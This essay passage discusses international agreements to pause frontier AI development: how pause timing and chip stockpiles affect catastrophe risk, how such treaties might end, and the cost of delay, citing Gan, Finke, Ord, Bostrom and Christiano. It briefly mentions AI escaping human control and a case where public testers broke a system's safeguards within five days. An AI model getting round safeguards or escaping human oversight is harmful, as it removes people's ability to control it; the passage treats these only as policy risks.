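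A jump in AI progress after a pause may even reduce the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety. The developer operates a fairly safe model during the pause, then uses its extra chips to move through the dangerous stages faster, so it spends less time operating each dangerous model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer spends it operating a much more dangerous model. The result assumes that each step of progress is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster progress makes each step more dangerous, even an early pause could raise the risk.

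Gan also describes a safer way to use the extra chips. In this model, computing power quadruples each year, so a developer that restarts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half. It can then use the rest for safety research. If it also spent the pause entirely on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%, even if that research were about 30% less productive than the main scenario assumes. The figures are illustrative, but they are a reason for an agreement to govern both the length of a pause and the pace of development afterwards.

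Governments could also limit the stockpile itself. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord suggested extending restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. He also thought a long moratorium might discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain over time, though many developers might wait just below the limit, ready to race when it ended.

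### How an agreement is meant to end

If an agreement pauses frontier AI development, someone has to decide when it is safe to resume. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines this decision for a cap on training compute signed by NATO members and China. Finke reviewed earlier treaties, including those on nuclear arms, warships and the ozone layer, and found that none set criteria for deciding when its purpose had been achieved. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

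Finke argues that states agreeing to limit AI may still have different objectives. They might fear AI that escapes human control, military AI that upsets nuclear deterrence, engineered pandemics or mass unemployment, and they might want to stop at different times depending on which of these they fear.

For example, suppose a two-year pause starts when the chance of losing control of AI is 20% and the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 10%. During the pause, governments improve vaccines and the screening of DNA orders, which cuts the pandemic risk to 4%. Alignment research makes no progress, and chips accumulated during the pause raise the risk of losing control to 24%. Two states that signed the agreement could see these results and disagree about whether the pause worked. A state that wanted protection from pandemics would call it a success and resume development, while one that feared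 loss of control would call it a failure, since resuming would now be more dangerous than if there had been no pause.

Finke rates seven exit arrangements on four tests. The most important is accuracy, which means that the arrangement tracks the real danger even when companies try to game it. Sovereignty, a less important test, means that the arrangement leaves states enough freedom to change their minds.

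| Exit arrangement | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
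| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. As an exit condition for an agreement, it is the most accurate option but is hard to define. Finke describes an AI system whose safeguards were attacked for 3,000 hours without any tester getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. An agreement that used the first test as its exit condition would have ended too soon.

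The high rating for verifying an absence of incidents seems too generous. Finke admits that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused harm, and that anyone wanting to prolong the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

Because nobody yet knows the right conditions for relaxing limits on AI, Finke recommends setting those conditions later. Countries took a similar approach to the ozone layer, agreeing in 1985 to study the problem and in 1987 to adopt binding limits. The AI limits would apply from the start and last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions, which would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement.

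Finke would also let a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, mainly in case a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If there were no such country, Finke would leave the clause out, because states have abused or disputed similar ones. North Korea used the NPT's exit clause in 2003, and many members still don't accept that it left.

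This is a sensible way to begin an agreement, but it makes the end risky because a state that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. It would already have its data centres, so it would not need four months to build any. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause for a similar reason. A pause suggests that development will resume automatically, whereas under a moratorium those who want to resume must make the case for it.

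Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, because leaders may postpone resuming development each time the agreed date arrives. Scher and colleagues want years of success in solving alignment problems before the limits end, but cautious governments might never agree that they had met this condition.

### The cost of waiting

Some states may want to leave an agreement because they think they are giving up too much. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and even reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 310 million would die during a five-year pause, though stronger AI could have saved only some of them. Lifland quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits.

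Bostrom calculates how much risk would be worth taking for people alive today. If superintelligence raised their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, they could accept up to a 97% chance that it killed everyone and still expect to live longer. If it raised that average only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Even so, Bostrom's more detailed models often favour a pause of months or a few years between building the system and fully releasing it.

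The usual reply is that people would keep the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow this, and Finke assumes that the use of today's AI would stay unrestricted. Plan A goes further. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe "economic growth roughly doubling every year" during the plan's slowdown.

This makes a short pause much easier to accept, especially since new drugs need years of human trials whether people or AI designed them. It is less convincing for a halt of several decades. An ageing country might then prefer the risks of stronger AI to a continued halt, and its voters would have understandable reasons.

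### Compared with the danger of racing

People who reject an agreement for these reasons often think that AI itself is not very dangerous. Paul Christiano, by contrast, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an agreement would remove 60% of the danger from AI. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate should support it as long as it adds less than 30 percentage points of risk through tyranny or war, but for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2%, that limit falls to 1.2 points.

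Supporters can also argue that governments can repeal a bad agreement, while the release of an uncontrollable superintelligence may be impossible to undo. That is a good reason to accept some risk from an agreement, provided repeal remains possible. But a government that had used the inspections to silence its opponents would not want to repeal the agreement, and few people would be left who could force it to.
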